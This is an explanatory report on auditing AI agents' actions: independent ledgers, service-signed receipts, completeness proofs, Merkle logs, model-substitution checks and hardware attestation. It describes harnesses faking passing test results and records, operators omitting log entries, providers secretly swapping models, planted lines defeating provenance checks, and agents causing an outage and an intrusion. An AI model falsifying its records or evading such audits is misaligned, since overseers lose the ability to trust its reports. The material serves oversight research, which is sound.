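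A harness can also give the model false results. In another test, the researchers intercepted a failing test result and replaced it with a pass before it reached the model or the record. The false result also entered the ledger, as part of the traffic with the model. But the ledger's process log contained the exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure. This revealed the substitution in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, and raised no false alarms in 14 honest runs. In two of the dishonest runs, the fault remained at the end. Claude judged both correctly when it had only the record, but incorrectly when it also had the ledger.

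All of these tests use coding tasks of at most seven minutes. They measure whether two accounts match, which is necessary for checking a verdict on an action but not sufficient, because a record can match the ledger perfectly and still lack the policy or the approval.

### Who could be the second writer

An outside ledger's independence depends on who runs it. In the earlier runs, both parts of the ledger used the same database account, and the harness had access to it. A harness could therefore have added entries under the other writer's name, though none of the five did. In the GPT-5.5 runs, each writer had its own account, and the only open network route went through the logging program. No outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. The operator could still rewrite the ledger, because whoever owns the database can remove its protections.

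The operator couldn't change the model provider's stored copies, so the researchers retrieved them for all 708 model calls from those runs. Every copy matched the ledger exactly, and the comparison gave the same findings whether it used the ledger or the provider's copies. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls and 234 of 316, all of which matched. The researchers collected the copies for the first three harnesses within 24 hours, so the test doesn't show what a reviewer could get months after an incident.

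A model provider is one of several possible second writers, and each can observe a different part of an action.

| Second writer | What it can record | What it can't observe | When it isn't independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway between the agent and its tools | Calls that pass through it | Calls by another route, and what the receiver did | The operator runs the gateway |
| Receiving service, such as a bank | The request that arrived and the service's response | Actions elsewhere, including on the agent's own machine | The service belongs to the operator or colludes with it |
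| Model provider | Text sent to the model and returned by it | Whether the harness carried out a call | The provider also runs the agent |
| Authorization server | Which grants it issued, and to whom | Whether the agent used them | The operator administers the server |

Gateways are usually the easiest to install. *Agentic process evidence* describes several ways to attach a recorder to an agent, including placing it on the path of the agent's calls, and cautions that each recorder captures only the calls that reach it. A gateway can still expose an omission in the agent's log, as with the unlogged fourth email in Zhao's case. To find a violation, the reviewer also needs a complete log of grants, because the gateway has no record of what anyone approved.

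The best record to use depends on the action. For a payment, the bank's record is hard to improve on. For a change to a file on the agent's own machine, no outside service receives anything, so the reviewer needs a log of processes and files like the one in the *Hearsay* ledger. A model provider's copy would establish what the model output, which matters if the operator blames the model for something the harness did.

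### Receipts signed by the receiving service

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, makes the receiving service the standard second writer. The preprint describes a protocol called Sello, which is meant to protect an agent's owner from both the agent and the operator that runs it. It works as follows:

1. The owner obtains an authorization token for the agent. The token contains the owner's public encryption key, and the token's issuer signs it so that the agent can't substitute another key.
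2. The agent presents the token to a service, which checks the signature and then carries out or refuses the request.
3. The service writes a receipt containing the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the time, and whether the result was success, error or denial.
4. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with the service's own key, and publishes it in a public log. Independent witnesses also sign the state of the log, so its operator can't remove a receipt unnoticed.
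5. The owner searches the log for a hash of the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the receipts.

An operator that controls the agent completely still can't forge a receipt, because it doesn't have the service's key. Anyone who steals that key can sign false receipts and backdate them. Sello therefore decides whether a receipt came before the theft was announced by the time the public log accepted it, and ignores the time written in the receipt.

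A receipt wouldn't always be enough for an outside reviewer because it holds only a hash of the input. To learn the amount of a payment, for example, the reviewer also needs the original request. Receipts are also encrypted for the agent's owner. If a customer owns an agent that another company runs, the customer can read the receipts and show them to a reviewer. But if a company runs its own agent, the reviewer has to ask the party under suspicion to decrypt them. Figuera suggests encrypting receipts for a regulator as well, but has not built this.

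Figuera compares Sello with seven other systems and finds that none has the receiving service sign. In most of them, the signing key belongs to the agent's platform or to a gateway that the operator runs. The comparison seems unfair to Signet, a system for agents' tool servers, because Figuera describes a version of it that lets the tool server sign its responses with its own key, a form of receiver signing.

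The larger obstacle is adoption, which Figuera puts at zero in 2026. Figuera concedes that services currently have no reason to issue receipts, though a law might require them or payment systems might not settle transactions without them. Until services issue receipts, a reviewer can't infer anything from a missing one. Reviewers can still use the ordinary records that receiving services keep, such as bank statements and mail delivery logs. The operator didn't write these records, though they lack Sello's protections against later editing.

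### Collusion and shared control

A second writer can lie too. Suppose a supplier and an employee of the company invent a delivery together, and the agent pays for it. The supplier signs a false receipt that matches the agent's log, so comparing the two records would not reveal the fraud.

Figuera's remedy is to involve more services, since a real action often leaves traces with several of them. A dishonest operator could then hide an action only if every writer that observed it left it out, or invent one only if every writer that should have observed it added it. In the example, a carrier with no record of the shipment would reveal the fraud. Figuera offers this as an extra layer of defence without a formal guarantee, and assumes that at least one of the services is honest. The remedy also requires the reviewer to know which writers should have a record, and it doesn't help when only one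 service could observe the action.

Records with different authors may still all be controlled by one company, which is a more common problem than conspiracy. In the December 2025 outage, Amazon's agent reportedly changed an Amazon system under permissions that Amazon administered. Even if the agent's log, the permission records and the affected system's logs had three different authors inside the company, an outsider who distrusted Amazon would have had only one source. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI was both the model provider and the operator, but its agents had acted on another company's systems. Hugging Face therefore had its own evidence, and it disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI had connected its agents to it.

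A mismatch between two parties' records doesn't by itself show which record is wrong. Dai and colleagues could attribute each mismatch to the harness because they assumed the party running the ledger was honest. A reviewer who can't assume this knows only that one of the two records is false or incomplete, and needs further evidence, such as the provider's copy, before reaching a verdict.

### What a signed operator log is still good for

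An operator could fairly object that this undervalues its signed log, since most disputes arise after the event and signing makes later editing harder. When an action first attracts attention weeks later, someone may be tempted to change the record. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a system meant to guard against this, in which a kernel on the user's own computer records agents' actions. The agents can't alter the log, and anyone who has kept an earlier fingerprint of it can check that the old entries are still there and unchanged.

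That protection holds against the agents, but someone with full administrative access to the computer can stop the kernel, edit the stored data and rebuild the log. Zhang excludes this case from PunkGo's guarantees. An operator normally has this access to its own machines, so a reviewer who distrusts the operator gains little from the log alone.

The reviewer gains considerably more if an outsider regularly receives a checkpoint of the log. The operator would then have to falsify an entry before sending the checkpoint, probably without knowing which of its agent's many actions anyone would later question. That makes a cover-up much harder, but it wouldn't have exposed the 28 false aider records or SWE-agent's missing calls, because those records were wrong from the start.

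A signed log is stronger evidence against its signer than in the signer's favor. If the operator's own log shows that the agent paid $5,400 without approval, the operator can't easily disown the entry and had little reason to invent it. If the log shows only approved payments, the reviewer has just the operator's word, and the operator benefits from that record.

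## Showing that nothing relevant was left out

A log that shows only approved payments is weak evidence that no unapproved payments took place, because the operator decides what the log contains. Missing entries can affect even a verdict on a single action, since many rules depend on what happened earlier.

### Rules that depend on earlier events

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a preprint on audit trails, treats the unit of harm as a sequence of steps rather than a single action. Some programs that control agents already apply rules to sequences. In *Sapien* (2026), a policy describes permitted sequences of tool calls, and a new call goes ahead only if it and the earlier calls could together begin a permitted sequence. In an example from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), a system rejects a call because the agent hasn't called the authentication tool first. A reviewer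 can't recompute either decision from a record of the disputed call alone, even if that record is accurate.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, write such rules as formulas. Their rule for destructive actions is

□ ∀a. (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

The square means "at every point in the record" and the diamond means "at some time in the past". The formula therefore requires an earlier approval for every destructive action a.

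They applied this rule and four similar ones to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a set of tests in which attackers try to misdirect an agent. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, the rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. In the banking tasks they flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs. AgentDojo's records contain no approvals, so every transfer looked unapproved, and the rules only picked out risky types of action. A company's own logs may hold more than these benchmark records.

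A gap in the history can change a verdict in either direction, depending on the rule.

| Rule | What one earlier record can show | What only a complete history can show |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to one supplier above $5,000 a day need approval | The total passed $5,000 | The total stayed within $5,000 |
| A deletion needs earlier approval | Someone approved it | Nobody approved it |
| No network call after reading customer data | The agent had read customer data | The agent had read none |

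A log that omits the $600 payment from the earlier example makes the forbidden $4,800 payment look allowed, and a log that omits an approval makes a permitted deletion look forbidden. A verdict of "allowed" on the $4,800 payment therefore depends on the list of the day's other payments being complete.

### What the records can prove

Zhao proves when records can and can't settle claims about many actions. The proofs use a simplified model with these assumptions:

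- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records. It may leave out an action that the claim covers, but it never records one that it didn't take.
- An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records what passes through it. The audited party can't alter or forge those records.
- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave that approval.
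- A complete record contains every event of its kind in its period.

A "world" is a possible history, including its records, that fits these assumptions. The claim is that every action in some period met a policy. A decision rule classifies the claim as "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable".

The earlier same-records lemma applies to sound rules, which never call a false claim supported or a true one contradicted. If the same records fit both a world where the claim is true and one where it is false, a sound rule must answer "undecidable", because either other answer would be wrong in one of those worlds. For example, suppose an agent's log lists two emails, both with valid grants. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without a grant and left it out of the log. The log is the same in both cases, so a reviewer can't tell from it whether every email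 the agent sent had a grant.

The one-exception proposition shows when a claim is certainly false. Suppose a policy requires a grant for every email, the records show an email that the claim covers, and a complete log of grants contains none for that email. The claim is then false in every world with those records. The email was sent, because independent writers are accurate and the audited party doesn't invent actions. A complete log would contain any grant that covered the email, so no such grant existed.

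Zhao then derives three corollaries about when no sound rule can answer "supported".

The coverage corollary applies when any world could contain one more violation without a change in the independent records. In that case, "supported" is never the correct verdict. If the claim is false, "supported" is wrong. If the claim is true, it would be false in a world where the agent also committed a violation and left it out of its log. The records are the same in both worlds, so by the lemma the verdict must be "undecidable". The corollary always applies to a rule that reads only the audited party's own records.

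The authorization corollary is the earlier result that independent records must show that a person approved the arguments a policy names. If they don't, all the records, including any confirmation in the agent's own log, could be the same even if nobody had approved those arguments, so the lemma applies again.

The integrity corollary is that signatures, hash chains and outside copies of a log's state cannot justify "supported" under the conditions of the coverage corollary. An omitted action was never in the log, so every signature and copy still verifies without it.

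A reader can check the proofs of these results by hand, without data, but they don't show how well auditors would do with real logs. Zhao has not tested the method, but suggests testing it by planting known violations in complete records, deleting some entries, and counting the correct and incorrect verdicts.

### Why violations are easier to prove than compliance

A reviewer can refute the claim that every email had a grant by finding one that didn't. But even a thousand emails with valid grants can't support the claim unless the reviewer also has evidence that would have shown any violation.

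Partial records are more useful for proving violations than for ruling them out. Investigators of the July intrusion could retrieve only some of the agent's logs, according to Hugging Face's account as Kuan, the developer of a logging tool for agents, described it to Help Net Security in *Halo-record*. Those logs can show some of what the agent did, but not that it did nothing else.

Even so, proving that a grant is missing requires a complete log of grants, as with tx-23. Such a log is usually easier to obtain than a complete record of the agent's actions, because one server may issue all the grants while the agent can act through many routes. Emailing a forbidden address is a violation that is even easier to prove, because the delivery record alone is enough.

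The corollaries give only the minimum a reviewer needs, so even an independent record may not be enough to support a claim. For example, a reviewer can use a gateway's log to show that every email complied, but only if the agent couldn't send email by another route.

### What happens if the assumptions are wrong

The lemma and corollaries don't depend on writers being honest or accurate. If writers can make mistakes or lie, more worlds fit the same records, so claims become harder to support. The one-exception proposition may not hold in that case, because its proof directly assumes that writers are honest and accurate.

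Assuming that the audited party never invents an action is reasonable when an invented entry would only count against that party. It is risky when a rule requires the agent to take an earlier step, such as checking a customer's identity, because a forbidden action looks allowed if the harness invents that step. The falsified aider records showed that a harness can easily record that tests passed when nobody ran them. Zhao's assumption covers only the actions that the claim is about, so the model allows the audited party to record an approval that nobody gave.

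Outsiders can also add false history. Kekatos and colleagues tested rules that check where information in an agent's action, such as a payee's details, came from. One line planted by an attacker defeated a simple version of this check in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The researchers fixed this by tying the information to the specific lookup that returned it, which didn't reduce detection or cause more false alarms.

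Independent writers can accidentally lose records, as happened with the authorization server's log for tx-31. If the team that exported the log hadn't mentioned the gap, a reviewer might have treated the log as complete, found no grant and reported a violation that never happened. A reviewer can partly guard against this by checking that the log contains grants known from other sources and has entries throughout the period.

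The assumption about signed-in accounts can also fail. Someone could use Alvarez's unlocked computer, or an agent that controls Alvarez's browser could press the approval button. The server would accurately record an approval from Alvarez's account that Alvarez hadn't given.

### Comparing two records in both directions

The most direct way to look for omissions is to compare the agent's log with an independent record of the same actions, in both directions, as described earlier. Zhao borrows this method from financial auditing, where the standard ISA 315 distinguishes occurrence (every recorded event happened) from completeness (every event was recorded).

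An entry that appears only in the agent's log may describe something that never happened, while one that appears only in the independent record, like the fourth email in the gateway's log, may mean that the agent's log is incomplete.

The comparison also makes it possible to measure coverage. Nian and colleagues propose a coverage rate for the actions that matter to a policy, but nobody can calculate it from the agent's log alone, because the log doesn't show how many actions are missing.

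Identical payments can hide an omission from the log. Suppose a bank statement shows two payments of $600 to a supplier, but the agent's log has only one. A program that checks only whether each bank payment appears somewhere in the log will match both to the same entry and miss the omission. Giving each payment an identifier that appears in both records prevents this, as does a rule that each entry can be matched only once.

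Dai and colleagues found the same weakness in their program for comparing harness records with an outside ledger. They gave a language model the comparison rules and asked it to add false messages that the program would miss. Over two rounds of 100 attempts in total, the program caught all 65 that used newly written text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the record. A stricter version, which let each ledger entry match only one message, caught all 50 attempts in the second round. However, it wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness, while the original version flagged none.

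Comparing the two records can't reveal an action missing from both. Zhao lists "that no action bypassed every recorded path" among the things that even the recommended evidence can't establish. An operator can reduce this risk by blocking other routes, for example by allowing the agent's computer to connect only to the gateway. The reviewer then needs evidence that the block was in place when the agent acted.

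### Advance lists and numbered entries

If someone knows beforehand which actions an agent should take, they can commit to a list and later check for missing entries. Zhu and Chang used this method for their 30 simulated transactions, and it would also suit scheduled payments. But whoever writes the list can leave something off, and nobody can list in advance everything an open-ended agent might do. Zhu and Chang's verifier therefore labels every passing result as valid only for transactions committed to the system.

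Kuan, writing as brian_kuan, made a similar point in *Show HN*, a Hacker News discussion of the logging tool. Kuan argued that checking against a list can expose a declared action with no record, but not an undeclared one, and that undeclared actions are what worries security teams most.

Numbering the entries can also reveal gaps. If an authorization server numbers its grants consecutively and its exported log jumps from 5530 to 5532, a grant is missing. But if the operator numbers the entries in its own log, it can delete one and renumber the rest. An action that nobody logged leaves no gap. Numbering also doesn't show whether entries are missing from the end, so the reviewer needs the total from someone else.

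### What an outside witness can detect

An outside witness provides that total. Kuan's open-source package, *halo-record*, writes an agent's actions to a hash-chained log. At intervals, the operator can send the number of entries and the latest hash to a witness, which stores both without seeing what the entries contain.

Suppose an agent's log gains 40 entries on Monday and 25 on Tuesday. On Tuesday night, the witness stores the entry count, 65, and the latest hash. On Wednesday, the operator deletes Tuesday's entries and rebuilds the chain. The agent then adds 30 entries, so the log has 70 entries and a valid chain. A reviewer recomputes the hash after the 65th entry and finds that it doesn't match the witness's copy, which shows that the first 65 entries are not the same as they were on Tuesday night.

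If the operator had turned the recorder off on Tuesday, the witness would have stored a count of 40 that night, and every later check would have passed. The same would have happened if the operator had deleted Tuesday's entries before sending the new values. The witness can't detect actions that nobody recorded, which the project's documentation lists as part of the problem, so the documentation's claim that an outside witness provides completeness is too strong. Zhao's integrity corollary implies that outside copies of a log's state can't establish that the log was complete in the first place.

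Frequent checkpoints leave the operator less time to delete entries unnoticed. Kuan also argues that a missed checkpoint is visible, so a customer would notice if a vendor delayed one. That works only if the customer knows the schedule and checks that the vendor keeps to it.

The reviewer must also have reason to trust the witness. The documentation acknowledges that an operator who runs the witness proves nothing to a customer about whether anything was left out. Kuan plans to fund the project by offering a hosted witness, but told Help Net Security that the tool's users are still mostly engineers and security researchers who are trying it out.

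The remedies detect different kinds of omission:

| What happened | Outside witness | Advance list | Independent record of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator deleted an entry after a checkpoint | Detects it | Detects it if the action was on the list | Detects it if the action passed through the independent writer |
| The operator deleted an entry before the next checkpoint | Doesn't detect it | Same | Same |
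| Nobody logged the action | Doesn't detect it | Same | Same |

### Merkle trees

To connect an early entry in a hash chain to the latest hash, a reviewer has to recompute the hash of every later entry. A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs, which makes checking a single entry much shorter.

The earlier toy hash can illustrate this. To combine two values, multiply the left one by 7, add the right one and keep the last two digits. For payments of 20, 50, 30 and 10 euros, the tree looks like this:

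| Level | Values |
|---|---|
| Payments | 20, 50, 30, 10 |
| Pairs | 90 (from 20 and 50), 20 (from 30 and 10) |
| Root | 50 (from 90 and 20) |

The single value at the top, called the root, depends on every payment. Suppose a reviewer has obtained the root from a witness and wants to check that the third payment was 30. The operator supplies only the neighbouring payment, 10, and the value for the first pair, 90. The reviewer calculates:

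7 × 30 + 10 = 220, which gives 20

7 × 90 + 20 = 650, which gives 50

The result matches the root, so 30 is in the log. If the operator had claimed the payment was 40, the same calculation would have given 20 instead of 50. The supplied values, 10 and 90, are called an inclusion proof. In a real tree, the software also hashes each entry before combining the hashes, and in practice nobody can find a false entry that gives the same root.

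Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Zhang measured proofs from the PunkGo log and found that 10,000 entries needed 14 hashes, or 448 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a longer log still begins with all the entries of an earlier one. Suppose the agent makes two more payments, of 60 and 40 euros. They combine to give 60, and the new root is 10:

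7 × 60 + 40 = 460, which gives 60

7 × 50 + 60 = 410, which gives 10

A reviewer who kept the old root, 50, needs only the value 60 to confirm the new root. If the new root is confirmed, the operator can't have changed the first four payments. Other log sizes can require more values, but *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives a maximum that works out at only 21 hashes for 1,048,576 entries.

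An inclusion proof can show that a grant is in the log but not that one is absent, so the reviewer needs every log entry to establish that no grant covered the email tx-23. The reviewer can then recompute the root from those entries and compare it with a witness's copy. If they match, nobody has withheld or changed an entry that was in the log when the witness received the root.

### What a transparency log can't prove

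Laurie and colleagues describe public logs for the certificates that identify websites. Companies called certification authorities issue these certificates, sometimes by mistake. Website owners can check new log entries for certificates they didn't expect, although the logs don't prevent mistakes.

The log's operator might show different people different versions of the log, each with valid proofs. Laurie and colleagues therefore state that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. People can expose this if they compare the roots they received. Zhang acknowledges that someone who runs PunkGo alone on one computer has nobody to compare with and would need to publish the roots elsewhere.

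A Merkle proof can't show that every action was logged. The completeness guarantee that Zhang lists for PunkGo covers only actions that agents submit to its kernel and that pass its checks. The kernel doesn't carry out the actions itself. An agent changes a file or runs a command and then reports it, so an action it doesn't report leaves no entry in the log.

PunkGo also leaves out, by design, actions that the kernel refuses. In a test with 20 submitted actions, it recorded only the 15 that were permitted. A reviewer couldn't tell from this log whether the agent had tried to change protected data.

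Certificate logs can discourage omissions. Laurie and colleagues intend browsers and other software to refuse certificates that aren't in a log, which would leave a certification authority with little reason to issue one secretly. *Merkle Tree Certificates*, an IETF Internet-Draft from July 2026, goes further by making the proof that a certificate is in the log part of the certificate itself.

Services that receive agents' requests could do the same. A bank could refuse any payment request that didn't come with proof that it was already in a log. Zhao recommends a related check for email, in which the gateway looks for a valid grant before delivering the message. Neither check would help with an action that has no outside receiver, such as reading a customer file on the agent's own machine. For a rule against network calls after reading customer data, the program that controls access to the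 files would have to record every read and be the agent's only way to open them.

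## Showing which model and software ran

A program that records every file an agent opens helps a reviewer only if it was running when the agent acted. The operator can hand over the program's code and its hash, but these don't show that the operator ran that version rather than an altered one. A reviewer can have the same doubt about which model ran.

### When a verdict depends on what ran

Most verdicts on single actions don't depend on which model and software ran. For example, a reviewer can tell whether a $4,800 payment broke the daily limit without knowing which model requested it.

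Some claims do depend on it:

- A rule may require a particular model, for example by allowing only a model that the firm has tested to handle customers' bank details.
- An operator may claim that an approved program checked a payment before it went out. Recomputing the check later gives the correct decision but doesn't show that anyone ran the check at the time.
- The reviewer may not be allowed to see the inputs. Proof that the right program processed them can then partly replace recomputation.

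Operators themselves may not know which model they are using. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a preprint on identifying models from their output, describes a market of providers, resellers and aggregators in which the customer sends a model's name and gets text back. Providers can save money by running a smaller model or a quantized one, which stores its weights (the numbers learned in training) with fewer bits. The preprint cites a study in which 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models gave outputs that didn't fit the published weights. Differences can also be accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug that degraded Anthropic's service for weeks before the company noticed.

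### Why the same prompt can give different text

A reviewer who checks a model by running it again on the same prompt will often get a different output. A language model gives a score, called a logit, to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software then usually adds random noise, scaled by a setting called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total. It generates the noise from a number called the seed, so a reviewer who has the seed can reproduce the noise.

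At temperature zero, the software adds no noise and picks the token with the highest logit. Even so, Karvonen and colleagues cite a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero gave 80 different outputs.

The differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, gives an extreme example:

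(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the 0.1 is too small to survive being added to such a large number.

A server handles requests in batches and groups its additions partly by batch size, so the order of additions can depend on other customers' requests. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by the software developer Willison, names this varying load as the main reason outputs differ. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on SGLang, a widely used program for running models, and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

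Most rounding differences have no visible effect. But if two tokens have almost equal scores, as "pay" and "hold" might for a payment agent, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs. *IMMACULATE* (2026) points out that the model then continues from that token, so the rest of the text may differ completely.

### Regenerating an output exactly

Xin and colleagues write a model's output as

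y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

Here x is the prompt, s is the seed, and M is the model's code and weights. D is the deployment, which includes the build of the inference software, the type of graphics processor (GPU) and how the model is split across GPUs. T is a set of fixed values that determine which calculation routines the server uses. B is whatever varies from moment to moment, such as the other requests in the batch.

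To regenerate y, a reviewer needs everything except B, and B must have no effect on the result. The reviewer also needs the tokenizer, which converts text into tokens, because a different one would give the model different input. Few outsiders can meet these conditions for a proprietary model because its provider keeps the weights private.

Someone also has to fix the seed before the run. If the operator can choose it afterwards, they can try seeds until the model produces the text they want, and a reviewer using the chosen seed would still reproduce that text exactly.

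Removing the effect of batch size used to slow servers substantially. Thinking Machines Lab published routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), these routines gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs with an overhead of about 61.5%, which SGLang's developers later reduced to about 34%. *CoRun* (2026) reports that such routines cut a server's throughput, the amount of text it generates per second, by up to 74%. The slowdown may also affect other customers. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), total throughput fell by 56% when only one of the eleven requests a server was handling needed a repeatable output.

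Newer designs try to keep the fast routines. *LLM-42* generates text at normal speed, then checks it and redoes any part that fails, but it checks only requests that need repeatable output. *CoRun* pads batches to a standard shape. Detent, a system by Xin and colleagues, fixes only the few values through which the batch influences the server's choice of routine. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the repeatable modes built into SGLang and vLLM, another program for running models. Detent's guarantee holds for one deployment and one set of fixed values, so a reviewer would need the same hardware and software to rely on it. The main tests used four H100 GPUs.

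Researchers disagree about how repeatable the built-in modes are. Xin and colleagues describe both modes as unaffected by the batch. *Vosti* (2026), a preprint that also varied how the server divided up a prompt and whether it reused earlier work, found mismatched logits in both. The different tests may explain part of the disagreement, although Xin and colleagues' definition of B includes the reuse of earlier work. A reviewer shouldn't rely on a setting's name, and can test the setting by sending the same request under several loads.

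### Checking an output despite rounding

Karvonen and colleagues designed a check that tolerates small differences. In their method, Token-DiFR, the provider and the reviewer use the same seed. The reviewer runs a trusted copy of the model over the prompt and the provider's output together, which is faster than generating the text again. For each position, the reviewer calculates how far the provider's token fell short of the reviewer's own choice:

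margin = maxᵢ(ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ) − (ℓ_c + T·g_c)

In this formula, ℓ is a token's logit, T is now the temperature, g is the noise produced by the seed, and c is the provider's token. If the reviewer and provider chose the same token, the margin is zero. Suppose the reviewer's totals are 9.42 for "hold", 9.40 for "pay" and 5.10 for "refund". The margin is 0.02 if the provider chose "pay" and 4.32 if it chose "refund". Rounding could explain the first margin, but the second is much harder to explain by rounding.

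The reviewer averages the margins over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold set from honest runs. In tests with honest providers, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. For two models of about 8 billion weights each, the number of tokens needed to detect a deviation depended on its size:

| Deviation from the claimed setup | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 | 100–500 |
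| Wrong seed | 100–500 |
| Model's working memory stored in 8 bits | About 1,000–5,000 |

With a larger model, the test couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest runs came from different types of GPU. When both sides used the same setup, it could reliably detect the difference with a few thousand tokens.

These numbers limit what the method can establish about one action. A payment request may contain only a few dozen tokens, and Karvonen and colleagues say single tokens usually carry too little information for a reliable decision. The method is better suited to checking whether a provider generally runs the model it advertises. It adds no cost for the provider, and customers can already use it on open models by sending requests at temperature zero, where there is no seed to share.

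A second method, Activation-DiFR, needs far less text. The provider saves short fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, and the reviewer recomputes them. Two tokens were enough to detect weights stored in 4 bits. But an operator could write any text it liked, run the model over it and produce valid fingerprints. The fingerprints show only that the claimed model processed the text, so a reviewer can't use them to settle whether a model asked for a disputed payment.

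Reviewers without the weights have to infer which model ran from the service's behaviour. *CertClaim* (2026) tests whether a coding agent's provider runs the model it claims to run. In its comparison, earlier methods that caught most substitutions also wrongly flagged 51–83% of honest services, while those with acceptably few false positives caught only 54–88% of substitutions. CertClaim caught every substitution in all settings but one, where it caught 80%, and wrongly flagged at most 7.1% of honest services. The preprint also considers a provider that recognizes test requests and answers them with the genuine model. Even if a provider doesn't do this, a service that passes today may have used another model on the day of the disputed action.

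### How hardware attestation works

Hardware attestation produces evidence while the software is running, so nobody has to regenerate anything. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that keeps a program's memory encrypted and inaccessible to the machine's owner. The processor can sign a report on what it loaded there.

TRACE is a specification for using such reports as evidence about AI agents. OPAQUE, a company that sells this kind of protected computing, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August that it would provide neutral governance for TRACE. It also said that the Coalition for Secure AI would host the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that the foundation and OPAQUE later removed all mentions of the coalition.

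AgenTrust's *cMCP*, the reference implementation, is a gateway between an agent and its tools. It works in five steps:

1. Before handling any calls, the gateway hashes its installed code, its policy files and its configuration. This hash is called a measurement.
2. The processor includes the hash in a report and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip maker.
3. The gateway checks each tool call against a policy written in Cedar, then allows it, blocks it or removes part of it. It adds the call and the decision to a hash chain.
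4. At the end of the session, the gateway signs a record that contains the measurement, the policy's hash and the state of the chain. The signing key never leaves the TEE.
5. The reviewer checks the processor's report against the chip maker's published keys, the hashes against the approved versions, and the record's signature and chain.

The reviewer needs to get the approved hashes from someone other than the operator, ideally by building the published code and hashing the result. On AMD and Intel processors, the first two steps can miss an altered gateway, because the gateway supplies its own hash for the processor to sign and could supply the approved version's hash instead. So the reviewer also has to check the processor's separate measurement of what it loaded at startup, and confirm that the measured software would start only the approved gateway.

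### What a TRACE record covers

The sample record in *TRACE v0.1* describes a payments agent. It contains the model's name, a hash of its weights, the processor's measurement, the policy's hash and version, and a hash of the tool calls. Together, these appear to fully identify what ran.

Current software supports only part of that. *cMCP* was released as a developer preview in June. In *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, Siddique (2026), OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains that cMCP's records cover the gateway. They show which tools the agent called, which policy the gateway had loaded and how it decided each call. A gateway that has access only to tool calls can't measure a model running on someone else's servers. If its record included a hash of the weights, that hash would be someone's claim rather than a measurement, even though the hardware-backed signature covered it. OPAQUE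 plans to extend the evidence to tool servers and to GPUs, where models run.

According to AgenTrust, the readable entries in the record give the tool's name, the class of data and the decision, so a reviewer would still need another source for the arguments that determine what the tool call does.

A reviewer should check two settings before accepting a record, because they can change what it means. In "advisory" mode, the gateway logs a denial but lets the call go ahead. In software mode, which works on any computer, the record has a signature but no hardware report to support it. The June version switched to software mode automatically if it found no suitable hardware. In that case, the current version starts only if the operator has chosen software mode.

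*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) has a trusted execution environment recompute randomly chosen parts of a proprietary model's computation, so outsiders never see the weights. In one configuration, this check had a 79.6% chance of detecting a provider that had replaced three quarters of the model's layers.

### What attestation leaves to trust

Siddique lists several things a reviewer still has to trust, including the chip maker, the processor's built-in software and the measured program itself. A program can run exactly as approved and still contain a bug. It can also apply the right policy to false inputs, and neither attestation nor replay can reveal that.

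Attestation also assumes that nobody tampers with the machine physically. Siddique acknowledges that researchers have extracted the keys that sign these reports from fully updated AMD and Intel systems, using equipment costing less than $1,000. Someone with such a key could sign a report about software that never ran. This matters most when the operator owns the machine, because the party under suspicion then has physical access. A machine in another company's data centre gives the reviewer better evidence, provided that company doesn't cooperate with the operator.

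When the measurement was taken also matters. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* warns that most systems check software only at startup, although an attacker may alter it later. AgenTrust's gateway produces a new report whenever its policy changes, but otherwise accepts each report for 24 hours by default.

Sahara AI's *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents* uses attestation to show that a guardrail, a program that filters an agent's answers, was running. The developer can keep the agent's instructions private, but the guardrail's code has to be public so that users can check its measurement. A dishonest developer can therefore study the code, find a way around it and still produce a valid proof. Sahara AI reports that its system made responses about 34% slower on average and that each attestation took about 100 milliseconds.

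### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical alternative that doesn't depend on a chip maker. It lets an operator prove that a stated program gives a stated result on some data, without disclosing the data. The operator first translates the program into equations. For a $4,800 payment under the $5,000 limit, they could be

e + 4,800 = t

t + r = 5,000

where e is the total of earlier payments, t is the day's total and r is the amount left under the limit. None of the three may be negative. If e is $150, then t is $4,950 and r is $50, and the operator can prove that it knows values that satisfy both equations without revealing them. If e is $600, r would have to be −$400, so no valid proof exists.

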